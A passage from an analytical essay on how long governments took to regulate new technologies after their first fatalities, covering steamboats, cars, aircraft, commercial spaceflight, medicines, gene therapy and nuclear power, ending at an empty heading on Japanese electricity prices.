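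Over the next 14 years, the Franklin Institute's findings became more widely available and boats acquired better equipment. The Institute had printed only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of the findings. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from them. Boilers had mostly exploded at or near docks, because the pump that fed them water ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning. Around 1850 many owners installed a separate pump that kept working at the dock.

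Steamboat owners on the western rivers, chiefly the Ohio and the Mississippi, now wanted a new law too, partly so that the government would pay for inspections. They also asked Congress to license engineers, which Langlois and colleagues suggest may have been a way to make other people pay for training. And they wanted Congress to drop the rule that an explosion was evidence of negligence.

The Act of 1852 gave them all of this and also set up a federal inspection service with the power to order changes at any time. Inspectors tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and the working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Boats had to carry a reliable supply of water to the boilers and a safety valve in a locked case, so that the crew could not tamper with the valve.

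Multiplying Langlois and colleagues' death rates by their estimates of distance travelled gives the following death tolls from boiler explosions on the western rivers. These exclude deaths from fires and sinkings.

| Period | Deaths from explosions | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1831–38, before the first Act took hold | 735 | 24.6 |
| 1839–52, under the weak Act | 1,557 | 9.2 |
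| 1853–60, under the strong Act | 578 | 2.8 |

In this table, the death rate fell almost as much after the weak law (62%) as after the strong one (70%). Some of the fall would have happened without either law, because explosions had been getting rarer per mile since the 1820s as boilermakers and engineers learned their trade.

Langlois and colleagues used a regression to separate the laws' effects from this trend, allowing for the age of the boats and how crowded they were. They found no significant effect of the 1838 Act. In their main model, explosions per mile after the 1852 Act were about 65% below what the trend alone would predict, and deaths were about 83% below. They also estimated that if the earlier pattern had continued, about 130 boilers would have exploded between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that did.

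The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice the actual rate in 1860, which suggests that the Act's benefit may have come partly from bringing forward improvements that would have happened anyway. The new pumps were also spreading at about the same time, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the inspections. Langlois and colleagues think that the government's research may have saved more lives than its rules did. This is possible, but their regression doesn't test it, and the effect they find for the 1852 Act is large.

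### Cars

Mary Ward died in 1869 when a steam car turned a corner and threw her from her seat. Her obituary, which Quartz quotes, described the car as "going at an easy pace". Earlier that decade, Parliament had limited mechanically powered vehicles to 4 mph and required somebody to walk in front with a red flag. These rules, aimed mainly at heavy steam engines, were stricter than any that drivers face today. No new law followed her death, and there were hardly any cars to regulate.

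Parliament was already loosening the rules for cars when one killed a British pedestrian. An Act that became law on 14 August 1896 ended the red-flag requirement and raised the speed limit to 14 mph. On 17 August, a car giving demonstration rides at the Crystal Palace in London hit and killed Bridget Driscoll. The inquest jury returned a verdict of accidental death. The Act came into force in November as planned, and motorists celebrated by driving from London to Brighton.

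In February 1899, Winn recounts, Edwin Sewell of the Daimler company was showing a car to an army officer when it ran out of control down a steep hill in Harrow, killing both men. The first British law that looks like a response to the danger came in 1903, seven years after Driscoll's death. It required number plates and driving licences and made reckless driving an offence, but it also raised the speed limit to 20 mph. Drivers did not have to pass a test until 1935.

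The courts also declined to treat cars as especially dangerous. Judges had held owners of steam traction engines liable for harm the engines caused, even if nobody had been careless. Oliphant describes how the Court of Appeal refused to extend this rule to motor vehicles in the case of a woman who hurt her foot when a London bus skidded on a greasy road. From then on, a pedestrian generally had to prove that the driver was at fault. Extending the rule would have made owners pay for the harm their cars caused, even if Parliament did nothing. Britain did not collect national figures on road deaths until 1926, when there were 4,886.

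In the United States, a court acquitted Arthur Smith, the driver who hit Henry Bliss in 1899. States began to set speed limits soon afterwards, starting with Connecticut in 1901, but Congress set no safety standards for cars in general until 1966. *In the Unlikely Event* (Kuenker, 2016) argues that decades of steamboat explosions and train collisions had led Americans to see disasters as unlikely and as a normal part of modern travel. This may have made them more willing to accept cars without federal safety standards. Cars also killed people a few at a time, so no single crash looked like a national disaster.

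The change came after November 1965, when the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed manufacturers for designing dangerous cars. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologised to a Senate subcommittee. President Johnson signed the vehicle-safety law that September. Nader's book had shifted the blame from drivers to manufacturers, and General Motors, the largest of them, had then made itself look guilty, though road deaths themselves had not suddenly changed.

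The number of lives the law saved is harder to estimate. National Safety Council figures, which Langlois and colleagues include for comparison with steamboats, show a pattern like the one on the rivers. Cars killed 18.2 people per 100 million vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s and 6.0 in 1957, a fall of two-thirds without any federal vehicle standards. Progress then slowed, and the rate was still 5.5 in 1967. By 1977, with the new standards in force, it had fallen to 3.4. At the 1967 rate, the same driving in 1977 would have killed about 64% more people.

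Some of that fall had other causes, such as better roads and the national 55 mph speed limit that Congress introduced after the 1973 oil crisis. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards had saved no lives overall, because drivers who felt safer took more risks and hit more pedestrians. Robert Crandall and John Graham found in 1984 that any such effect was much smaller than the protection the standards gave people inside the car.

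### Aircraft

Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge was the first person to die in the crash of a powered aeroplane. On 17 September 1908 he was Orville Wright's passenger in a trial for the US Army at Fort Myer, Virginia, when a propeller split and the aircraft fell to the ground in front of a crowd. Wright was badly hurt, but he returned the following summer to finish the trials, and the Army bought a Wright aircraft.

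Britain acted faster than the United States, although it was protecting different people. Winn records that Charles Rolls, co-founder of Rolls-Royce, died in July 1910 when his aircraft broke up at a flying display. In June 1911 Parliament let the Home Secretary forbid flying over particular areas to protect people on the ground. This did nothing to make aircraft safer for pilots.

For almost 18 years after Selfridge's death, the US government did not license civilian pilots or inspect their aircraft. After the First World War, pilots bought cheap surplus military aeroplanes and toured the country selling rides and performing stunts, and some crashed. Companies that wanted to build airlines saw the crashes as a threat to their business. They doubted that passengers, investors or insurers would trust aviation until somebody set standards, and they didn't want 48 states to set different ones,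 so they asked Congress to regulate their industry.

In September 1925 the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm over Ohio, killing 14 men. The disaster helped to get politicians' attention, and President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board to review American aviation. The Air Commerce Act, which he signed on 20 May 1926, put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, setting traffic rules and running navigation aids. The industry's demands explain the Act's contents better than the accident does, because the airship was a military craft and the Act dealt with civil flying.

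Thirty years later Congress reacted more directly to accidents, though not to the first ones. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. They were flying outside controlled airspace, where pilots relied on seeing each other in time. Congress provided money for radar and controllers, and in 1957 it set up a temporary board to modernise air traffic control. In April and May 1958 two airliners collided with military jets, one over Nevada and the other over Maryland, killing another 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill the day after the Maryland collision. President Dwight Eisenhower signed it on 23 August, creating the Federal Aviation Agency, with control over both civil and military traffic.

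The most important reform, a single authority over civil and military flights, is a better match for the collisions of 1958 than for the Grand Canyon collision, which people often credit with creating the agency. Neither aircraft at the Grand Canyon was military. Controllers with radar might have saved those passengers by keeping the aircraft apart, and Congress had already started paying for that.

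### Commercial spaceflight

In the cases so far, Congress and Parliament mostly didn't act before anybody died, though they could have. For private spaceflight, Congress legally required the regulator to wait. A December 2004 law gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the successor to the agency of 1958, authority over the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, but barred it from using most of that authority for eight years. This "learning period" was meant to let a new industry develop without heavy regulation. Passengers sign a form acknowledging that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

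The law has an exception for accidents. PolicyRisk's *License applications and requirements*, which reproduces the statute, gives the exact terms. During the learning period, the FAA may restrict or prohibit a design feature or operating practice only if one of two things has happened on a licensed or permitted commercial human spaceflight:

- the feature or practice has "resulted in a serious or fatal injury" to crew, government astronauts or other people aboard;
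- it has contributed to an unplanned event, or a series of them, that "posed a high risk" of causing such an injury.

The FAA must also describe the incident that justifies the rule. A near miss is enough, so the agency does not have to wait for a death. The exception allows the FAA to act but does not require it to. The agency also keeps its separate power to protect people on the ground, which it has used to set medical and training requirements for crews.

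One accident has met these terms. On 31 October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over California during a test flight, killing the co-pilot and seriously injuring the pilot. Its tail could swing upwards to slow the craft as it fell back to Earth, and a lock held the tail in place until the pilots needed it. The co-pilot was supposed to release the lock at 1.4 times the speed of sound but released it at about 0.8, and the air forced the tail up and tore the craft apart. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, examined the crash. Its report, *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo*, gives the probable cause as the failure of the builder, Scaled Composites, to guard against a single human error that could destroy the vehicle. It also criticises how the FAA had evaluated the company's hazard analysis.

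The FAA issued no new rules after the crash, and the NTSB had not recommended any, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). The NTSB asked for guidance on human error and better evaluation of permits. SpaceNews reported that Virgin Galactic added a device to stop pilots unlocking the tail too early. In November 2015, 13 months after the crash, Congress moved the end of the learning period from April 2016 to October 2023.

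This was arguably reasonable, because the company had fixed the fault and only its own craft used that kind of tail. The accident also showed little about the general risk of commercial suborbital flights. The Congressional Research Service calculates a catastrophic failure rate of 2.78%, but this is based on one failure in 36 launches, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07% to 14.5%. The FAA could have used the exception to ban an unprotected tail lock. The exception's weakness is that it probably didn't let the FAA require every company to design against single human errors, which was the broader failing that the NTSB identified.

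Congress has now extended the learning period eight times. *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report updated on 17 November, gives the current end date as 1 January 2028. In 2023 the FAA said that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, advised letting the period expire. But in April 2025 an industry committee that the FAA had convened found no urgent need for a new framework. Even if Congress does not extend the period again, the FAA cannot start proposing general rules until 2028, and final ones would take longer.

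The Congressional Research Service also says a high-profile accident could push Congress and the FAA to write rules quickly, whether or not they were ready. No tourist or government astronaut has yet died on a commercial flight. The SpaceShipTwo co-pilot who died was a professional testing an experimental craft, and the public might react quite differently to the death of a paying passenger.

### What moved lawmakers

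The table measures each lag from the first widely known death, or the first recorded one for steamboats.

| Case | First fatality | First national safety rule | Lag | What came shortly before the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1830 | 1840 | 10 years | A parliamentary inquiry |
| American steamboats | 1816 | 1838 | 22 years | The *Moselle* explosion |
| British cars | 1896 | 1903 | 7 years | More cars and complaints about reckless drivers |
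| American cars | 1899 | 1966 | 67 years | Nader's book and the General Motors scandal |
| American aircraft | 1908 | 1926 | 18 years | Lobbying by the industry |
| American spaceflight | 2014 | None by November 2026 | 12 years so far | |

The first death did not produce the law in any of these cases. The lag between the two depends on what counts as a safety rule. If we count only rules strong enough to matter, it was 36 years for steamboats and 59 for British railways.

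Large accidents led to legislation much faster. Congress took 73 days to act after the *Moselle* and 95 after the Maryland collision, and Parliament took 79 after Armagh. In each case, much of the work had been done before the accident. The Senate had passed a steamboat bill, the Board of Trade had written its requirements for brakes, and an adviser to Eisenhower had recommended an independent aviation agency in 1957. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which a crisis helps an existing proposal pass.

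But a large accident wasn't enough by itself to produce a law. The *Helen McGregor* accident killed about 60 people and led only to a research grant. Abergele, like Armagh, involved vehicles running away down a slope, yet Parliament still left brakes and signals to the companies afterwards. The later accidents may have led to laws partly because they killed more people, but 21 years of experience with better brakes and signals must also have made it easier for Parliament to insist on them. The steamboat Act of 1838 was passed the fastest of the three laws, and it had no measurable effect.

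American cars are the clearest case of deaths accumulating without a disaster to focus attention on them, and they had by far the longest lag between the first deaths and regulation. Congress acted only after people changed their minds about who was to blame.

The industry's own wishes mattered in several cases. Western steamboat owners supported the strong Act of 1852, and aircraft companies asked for the law of 1926. Spaceflight companies have mostly asked for delay. Before the FAA disbanded its advisory committee in 2025, the members who flew people into space agreed unanimously that the learning period was crucial. Yet RAND has pointed out that a crash by one company could frighten away every company's customers, which is what worried the early airlines. The difference may be that the airlines wanted the government to ground reckless competitors. Only three American companies can currently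 launch people into space, and none has much to gain from a licence that would keep out low-cost amateurs.

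## What followed the first deaths from new medicines and experimental treatments?

Governments have often acted within a year of the first widely reported deaths from a new medicine, far sooner than they did for railways or cars. But their rules did not always address what had gone wrong. In the earliest case, judges restricted a treatment after hearing evidence that something else had killed the patient.

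### Blood transfusion

In the winter of 1667–68 the Paris physician Jean Denis transfused calf's blood into Antoine Mauroy, a former valet who had been running naked through the streets for four months. Denis wanted to cool Mauroy's blood, which he believed was overheated, and two transfusions seemed to work. Mauroy slept for ten hours, woke lucid and stayed well for about two months. When he fell ill again, his wife begged for a third transfusion.

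Most of what we know about the next few days comes from Denis, an interested party. He wrote in *An Extract of a Printed Letter, Addressed to the Publisher* that a surgeon put a pipe into Mauroy's arm, but Mauroy had a violent fit and the surgeon gave up before any calf's blood flowed. Mauroy died the next night. His widow refused an autopsy and had him buried before dawn. About two months later, Denis heard that three physicians were offering her money to accuse him of killing her husband, so he went to court first.

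The criminal court at the Châtelet in Paris ruled on 17 April 1668. Scientific American's *Blood Lust* says the court found that a group of physicians had murdered Mauroy, while an essay on Brewminate says it found that his widow had poisoned him. The extract that Denis published is more tentative. In it, the court cites evidence that the widow had put powders in Mauroy's broth and that he had accused her of giving him arsenic, and orders her to appear for questioning. This evidence makes poisoning look likely, but nobody opened the body, and the extract contains only what Denis chose to print.

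The court nevertheless forbade human transfusions without the approval of physicians from the Paris Faculty of Medicine, where transfusion had powerful opponents. *Guérir de la folie* (Andrault, 2014) adds that offenders risked prison, and that a higher court, the Parlement of Paris, banned the practice altogether on 10 January 1670. The Parlement's reasons are unknown.

Another of Denis's patients had died before Mauroy. The English surgeon Soden, in *A Case of Hæmorrhage from Inversion of the Uterus*, counted two deaths among five patients. The earlier death, of a Swedish nobleman whose own doctors had given up on him, led to no court case.

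Doctors did not take up transfusion again for about 150 years. Scientific American attributes the gap to the Châtelet's ruling, but the evidence for this is weak, because English doctors also gave up transfusion even though no English magistrate had restricted it. When the London obstetrician James Blundell revived it in 1818, he used human blood, because dogs he had given another species' blood usually died within days. *The History of Blood Transfusion Prior to the 20th Century* (Learoyd, 2012) counts ten transfusions by Blundell and his colleagues up to 1829, of which at most four succeeded.

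By the 1880s British doctors had again abandoned transfusion in favour of salt water, though no ban required it. Transfusion became a standard treatment only after scientists discovered blood groups in 1900 and, about 15 years later, a practical way to stop donated blood from clotting.

A better argument that the ban did harm is that human-to-human transfusion could have saved some patients who were bleeding to death, even though doctors knew nothing of blood groups. Rowlinson's *On the First Medical Blood Transfusion Between Human Subjects, 1818* cites an estimate that about 64% of transfusions between randomly chosen people would be compatible. Claude Tardy, a Paris physician, had already published a treatise on human-to-human transfusion in 1667. The ban may have stopped somebody in Paris from trying it, but it doesn't explain why nobody tried it in London.

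If arsenic killed Mauroy, the restriction was misdirected, but it probably still protected patients. After his second transfusion, Mauroy passed urine as black as soot, which doctors now recognise as a sign that the body is destroying the donor's red blood cells.

### Contaminated antitoxin in 1901

Diphtheria, which killed many children, became treatable in the 1890s with serum from horses. Laboratories injected the horses with rising doses of diphtheria toxin until their blood contained enough antitoxin, then drew the blood and bottled the serum. In autumn 1901 a horse called Jim, which had supplied the St. Louis health department with more than 30 quarts of serum, developed tetanus. Officials had the horse destroyed but released some of its last serum. Because older stocks had run out, they had labelled this serum with the date of an earlier bleeding and skipped the usual test on guinea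 pigs. Thirteen children who received it died. Soon afterwards, nine children in New Jersey died from contaminated smallpox vaccine (Junod, 2002, *Biologics Centennial*).

President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Biologics Control Act on 1 July 1902, about eight months after the first death in St. Louis. Companies now needed a federal licence to sell vaccines and serums across state lines, and had to label them with an expiry date. Junod found that the signing attracted no publicity. The medical society of the District of Columbia had proposed the bill, and the commercial manufacturers wanted it because they hoped federal licences would get rid of careless producers and discourage health departments from making more of their own serum. Like the airlines of the 1920s, they saw other people's accidents as a threat to their business.

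The Act dealt with the right problem, but it covered only trade between states, so it would not have applied to serum that St. Louis made and used in its own city. Officials at the Public Health Service, which ran the scheme, went beyond the Act's text by setting potency standards and arranging for government approval of each batch before release. For years, however, they believed that they could not refuse a licence to a product merely because it was useless. They therefore interpreted the law as covering a narrow range of products, so that fewer worthless medicines would carry a government licence.

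Prussia had acted before any such disaster. *The Diphtheria Cure*, a report from March 1895, describes a meeting of the Prussian board of health the previous November, about three months after a German company began selling antitoxin. The bacteriologist Robert Koch warned that bad serum would discredit a good remedy, and the board decided that all serum must pass tests of purity and strength before use. Joseph Kinyoun, who ran the American government's bacteriology laboratory, reported this home and predicted that worthless products would soon appear in the United States. A more direct warning came in February 1901, when *Tetanus in Diphtheria Antitoxin* reported about twenty deaths in Italy from serum made in Milan. The United States acted 17 months after that report.

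The scare probably killed people too. Diphtheria deaths in Chicago rose by a third in November 1901 as parents refused antitoxin. This is one month in one city, so some of the rise may have had other causes. Doctors at the time also worried that people would refuse treatment. *New York Medical Jurisprudence Society* (1902) records a speech by W. R. Inge Dalton, who thought the loss of trust in antitoxin and vaccine was a greater cause for alarm than the deaths. If he was right, much of the benefit of licensing came from persuading parents to accept a treatment that was nearly always safe.

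### Elixir Sulfanilamide

The next major drug law, the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, prohibited false statements about a medicine's ingredients but did not require anyone to test it. In 1937 a chemist at the S. E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide by dissolving the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous industrial solvent. The solvent made up 72% of the mixture, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Federal inspectors seized almost all of the 240 gallons the company had made, on the grounds that calling the product an "elixir" was misleading. Massengill pleaded guilty to misbranding and paid a fine of about $26,000.

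Officials had been trying to replace the 1906 law since 1933. Makers of patent medicines and newspapers that depended on medicine advertisements opposed their bill. Congress also spent years arguing over which agency should police advertising. The Senate had passed a version in March 1937, before the first deaths.

That version did not require companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, asked for this requirement in his report on the poisonings that November, and Congress added it to the stalled bill. The case only partly fits the usual account, in which a disaster opens a policy window for a finished proposal. The existing bill saved time, but Congress added the clause that would have saved the elixir's victims only after the poisonings.

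The 1938 Act required a company to send the FDA evidence that a drug was safe, and allowed it to start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a 2026 critique, argues that lawmakers hastily committed drug development to animal tests, which often predict human reactions badly. The elixir is a poor example of this, because diethylene glycol also poisons animals and a simple test would have exposed it. The Act also didn't specify which tests a company should use.

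This law addressed the cause of the deaths better than any other law in this section, and the United States has had no comparable poisoning since. Manufacturers elsewhere have repeated the mistake. *Diethylene glycol* lists fatal poisonings in Argentina, Bangladesh, India and Nigeria between 1990 and 1998.

### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe defects, often with shortened or missing limbs, and many of them died in infancy. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in West Germany in November 1961.

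The 1938 Act had already kept thalidomide off the American market. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer reviewing the application, had helped test the elixir on animals as a student in 1937. She kept asking the American licensee for better evidence of safety, and each request restarted the 60-day review period. Meanwhile, the company had given the drug to about 20,000 Americans through their doctors in what it called clinical trials, which the law hardly restricted. The FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States, some of them to women who had got the drug abroad.

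Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. His bill would have made companies license their patents to competitors after three years. He also wanted them to prove that their drugs worked, so that patients would stop paying for useless ones. By July 1962 his colleagues had removed the patent provisions and weakened much of the rest. On 15 July, the Washington Post published the story of Kelsey and thalidomide. Congress then strengthened the bill, though without restoring the patent provisions, and President John F. Kennedy signed it 87 days after the article appeared.

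The new law required companies to show that a drug was effective, using well-controlled studies. That requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because it was an effective sedative. The FDA approved it in 1998, under the 1962 standard, for a complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against pregnancy. Other parts of the law were more relevant to what had happened with thalidomide. Companies could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had missed a deadline, and researchers generally had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent.

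The number of victims in a country doesn't explain when it tightened its drug laws. West Germany had thousands, but it did not require proof of safety and effectiveness before sale until it passed a new drug law in 1976. The United States had very few victims but acted sooner, helped by a bill in Congress and public admiration for a heroine.

### Did the 1962 law cost more than it saved?

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attack on the 1962 law. He built a statistical model of the number of new drugs introduced each year from 1948 to 1962, based chiefly on the size of the prescription market. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but the actual average was about 16. Peltzman blamed the law for the whole shortfall.

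He then estimated what those missing drugs would have been worth to patients, using doctors' willingness to prescribe a drug at a given price as the measure of its value. He reasoned that if many new drugs were useless, doctors would gradually learn this and prescribe them less, so he could estimate how much money patients had wasted from the fall in demand after a drug's first years. He found little sign that the law had prevented much such waste. Overall, he calculated, the law had harmed patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines.

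Critics disputed both steps of this argument. New drug introductions had peaked in 1959 and were falling well before the law could have had any effect. The FDA also argued that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed, so many of the missing ones may have been minor variations on existing products.

In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If whatever caused the British fall also affected American companies, it accounts for a large part of the shortfall Peltzman found. American research would still have been only about half as productive as it would otherwise have been, and stricter regulation is the most obvious explanation for that difference.

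Peltzman's method for valuing drugs also relies on doctors noticing which ones work. The 1962 law made the FDA review the effectiveness of drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 it had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as not effective. Doctors had been prescribing some of them for decades, which suggests the market was much worse at removing useless drugs than Peltzman assumed.

The law probably delayed or prevented some good drugs, though his figure probably overstates the loss. Calling the law excessive would require knowing how many lives those drugs would have saved, which neither side could measure.

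### Gene therapy

Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had a mild form of an inherited disorder that keeps the liver from clearing ammonia properly, and he controlled it with drugs and diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a University of Pennsylvania trial testing the safety of a treatment meant for babies with the fatal form. Doctors infused a weakened cold virus carrying a working copy of the affected gene into the artery supplying his liver. His immune system reacted severely, his organs failed, and he died four days later. He was the first person whose death doctors publicly attributed to gene therapy.

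FDA inspectors found serious lapses. Gelsinger's ammonia level just before treatment was higher than the trial's rules allowed. Earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions bad enough that the researchers should have paused the trial and told the agency. The consent form didn't mention that monkeys had died after receiving high doses of a similar virus. James Wilson, who led the research institute, had founded a company with a financial interest in the work. Following the rules might not have saved Gelsinger, since another volunteer had received about the same dose without serious harm, but a pause after the earlier reactions would at least have delayed his treatment.

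The FDA stopped that trial and in January 2000 suspended every gene-therapy trial at Wilson's institute. In 2005 the university and a Washington hospital that had taken part agreed to pay the government a total of just over $1 million, without admitting wrongdoing. Wilson accepted restrictions on his clinical research until 2010. Congress passed no new law, because the FDA already had the power to halt trials.

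The investigation also uncovered unreported problems well beyond Pennsylvania. The National Institutes of Health asked other researchers who used the same type of virus for their records, and learned of 691 serious adverse events. Researchers had reported only 39 of them as promptly as the agency's rules required. Many of these patients were already very ill, so the treatment did not necessarily cause the events, but the missing reports made it hard for regulators to look for a pattern.

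The number of new gene therapy trials worldwide fell from 117 in 1999, the year Gelsinger died, to 96 in 2000, then rose to 108 in 2001. This was a limited decline, although people often say that his death set the field back by a decade. Investors became wary, but they were abandoning biotechnology companies generally after the stock market fell in 2000. From 2002, several children in a French trial developed leukaemia because the treatment had switched on a cancer gene, and regulators halted trials again. Wilson's laboratory turned to a different family of viruses that provoked weaker immune reactions, and companies later used some of them in approved treatments. Researchers therefore spent some of the delay finding safer methods, which the field would have needed anyway.

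These newer viruses can also kill at high doses. In March and June 2025, the American company Sarepta disclosed that two teenage boys who could not walk had died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In July it emerged that a 51-year-old man had died in a trial of another Sarepta treatment that used the same virus. The FDA suspended the related trials and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused at first but agreed three days later. A week after that, the agency let it resume treating boys who could still walk. In November the FDA added its most serious warning to the label and restricted the drug to patients who can walk.

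This response was narrower than the one in 2000. By mid-2025 doctors had given Elevidys to about 900 patients, so the agency could see that both deaths were among older, heavier boys, who receive a larger total dose. After Gelsinger's death the agency had just 18 volunteers to learn from. In 2025 it also faced angry families, for whom a halt meant losing a treatment while their sons' muscles wasted away. It is harder to judge whether the restriction was strict enough, because Elevidys had missed the main goal of its largest trial, and a treatment with doubtful benefits can justify very little risk.

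In May 2025 the FDA halted Rocket Pharmaceuticals' trial of a gene therapy for a rare heart disease after a patient died. In August it let the trial resume at a lower dose.

### Why medicine was faster

| Case | Who took the blame | Time to the main response | Harm by then | What already existed | Did the response address the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfusion, Paris | Denis, the widow and rival doctors | A few months to the restriction, about 2 years to the ban | 2 of Denis's 5 patients dead | Courts and a medical faculty | Probably not |
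| Antitoxin and vaccine, US | City officials and manufacturers | 8 months | More than two dozen children dead | A federal laboratory, but no bill | Partly |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, US | The manufacturer | 8½ months | 105 patients dead | The FDA and a bill | Yes |
| Thalidomide, US | The drug companies | 10½ months from the German withdrawal | 17 American births affected, over 10,000 worldwide | The FDA and a bill | Partly |
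| Gelsinger, US | The researchers and their university | 4 months to the wider suspension, no new law | 1 dead | The FDA | Partly |

Regulation of medicine looks fast partly because the delay is measured from the first death. A poisonous batch kills many people within weeks, so the first death and the disaster come almost together. Measured from the disaster, transport regulation was faster. Parliament acted 79 days after the Armagh rail disaster, while Congress took eight and a half months to act after the elixir deaths. In these cases, medicine mostly avoided the long run of scattered deaths before the disaster. When a drug did cause scattered deaths, as dinitrophenol did in the 1930s, Congress was slow too.

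Having an agency probably made the most difference. The FDA could stop Gelsinger's trial without asking Congress, and Kelsey could withhold approval of thalidomide before most Americans had heard of it. British railway inspectors, by contrast, spent decades recommending brakes they had no power to require. An agency also employs people who have dealt with a problem for years and know what powers they lack, which is why Wallace could ask for a specific new clause within weeks of the poisonings.

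It also helps if the danger lies in a product people can identify. Inspectors could trace the elixir bottle by bottle, and chemists could show what was wrong with it. Hospitals, by contrast, struggled even to reproduce the software faults behind the radiation-machine overdoses of the 1980s. After a road death, people can nearly always blame a driver or a pedestrian instead of the car.

Sympathy for the victims is a less convincing explanation. Many of the dead in 1901 and 1937 were children who had taken what a doctor gave them, so nobody could call them reckless. But there were also children on the train at Armagh, and many pedestrians killed by cars had done nothing wrong. Sympathy may be necessary for a quick law, but it did little to bring one about when people died one at a time.

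Ready-made proposals clearly helped in 1938 and 1962. In 1901 there had been only talk of regulation, according to Junod, but Congress still acted within eight months, perhaps because the bill was short and the industry supported it. A proposal written before an accident can also bring in rules for a different problem. Kefauver's requirement that drugs work came from an investigation of prices, and it has changed medicine far more than the provisions that addressed thalidomide's harms.

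## When has the reaction to an accident done more harm than the accident?

Economists could not tell whether the 1962 drug law caused more deaths than it prevented, because nobody can count the patients a drug would have helped if it had been developed. The evidence on nuclear power is better. When a country closes reactors, other power stations burn more fuel and electricity often costs more, and economists can measure both. Their estimates suggest that some retreats from nuclear power killed more people than the accidents that prompted them, but each estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

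### The first nuclear deaths

In August 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, when he dropped one onto it and set off a burst of radiation. He died 25 days later. The following May his colleague Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a metal shell just clear of the same core. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. The laboratory then had its scientists run such experiments by remote control instead of by hand.

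In January 1961 an operator at SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho, pulled the central control rod out much too far. The surge of power killed him and two other men. Afterwards, designers made sure that withdrawing any single rod could not start a chain reaction.

These deaths changed how people worked with nuclear materials but hardly affected the public. All five men worked at remote sites for the army or its bomb laboratory. American power companies began ordering reactors in large numbers in the mid-1960s.

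### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, so part of the core melted. The containment building kept in almost all of the radioactive material.

*Three Mile Island*, a history of the accident, reports that federal experts projected about one fatal cancer among people living within 50 miles. Paul Milvey, a professor at a New York medical school, suggested there could be as many as 50 deaths over 25 years. Chauncey Kepford, a chemist representing an anti-nuclear group, told Congress that hundreds or even thousands might die. He believed the worst exposure had happened beyond the range of the ground monitors, but aerial surveys showed radiation levels falling with distance.

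A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then changed its approach to operator training, emergency planning and the design of equipment for human use. In December 1979 the industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to the newsletter The Option Space, the institute compared plants' performance and shared the results among its members, which put pressure on the weaker operators. These measures addressed the cause of the accident, so they are hard to call excessive in principle.

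Reactor orders in the United States collapsed before the accident, which weakens the more serious charge that the accident ended reactor construction there. By 1983 companies had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, nearly 45% of all the commercial capacity they had ordered, according to Power Magazine's *Abandoned Nuclear Power Projects*. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, by the energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman, shows that about 40% of the cancellations happened before 1979. Companies placed their last order in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

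The industry had several other problems. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth fell to around 3% after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Power companies usually aimed for 15–20% more capacity than they needed at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates then peaked at around 20%, which badly hurt projects that had to borrow heavily for years before they earned anything. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had not had a comparable accident.

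The accident still made some difference. Reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 took unusually long to build, perhaps because they were half finished when the rules changed. Koomey and Hultman think the other problems together mattered more. That is plausible, but they did not do the state-by-state analysis that could have separated the causes. Their evidence mainly rules out the claim that one accident ruined a healthy industry.

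### Higher electricity prices in Japan

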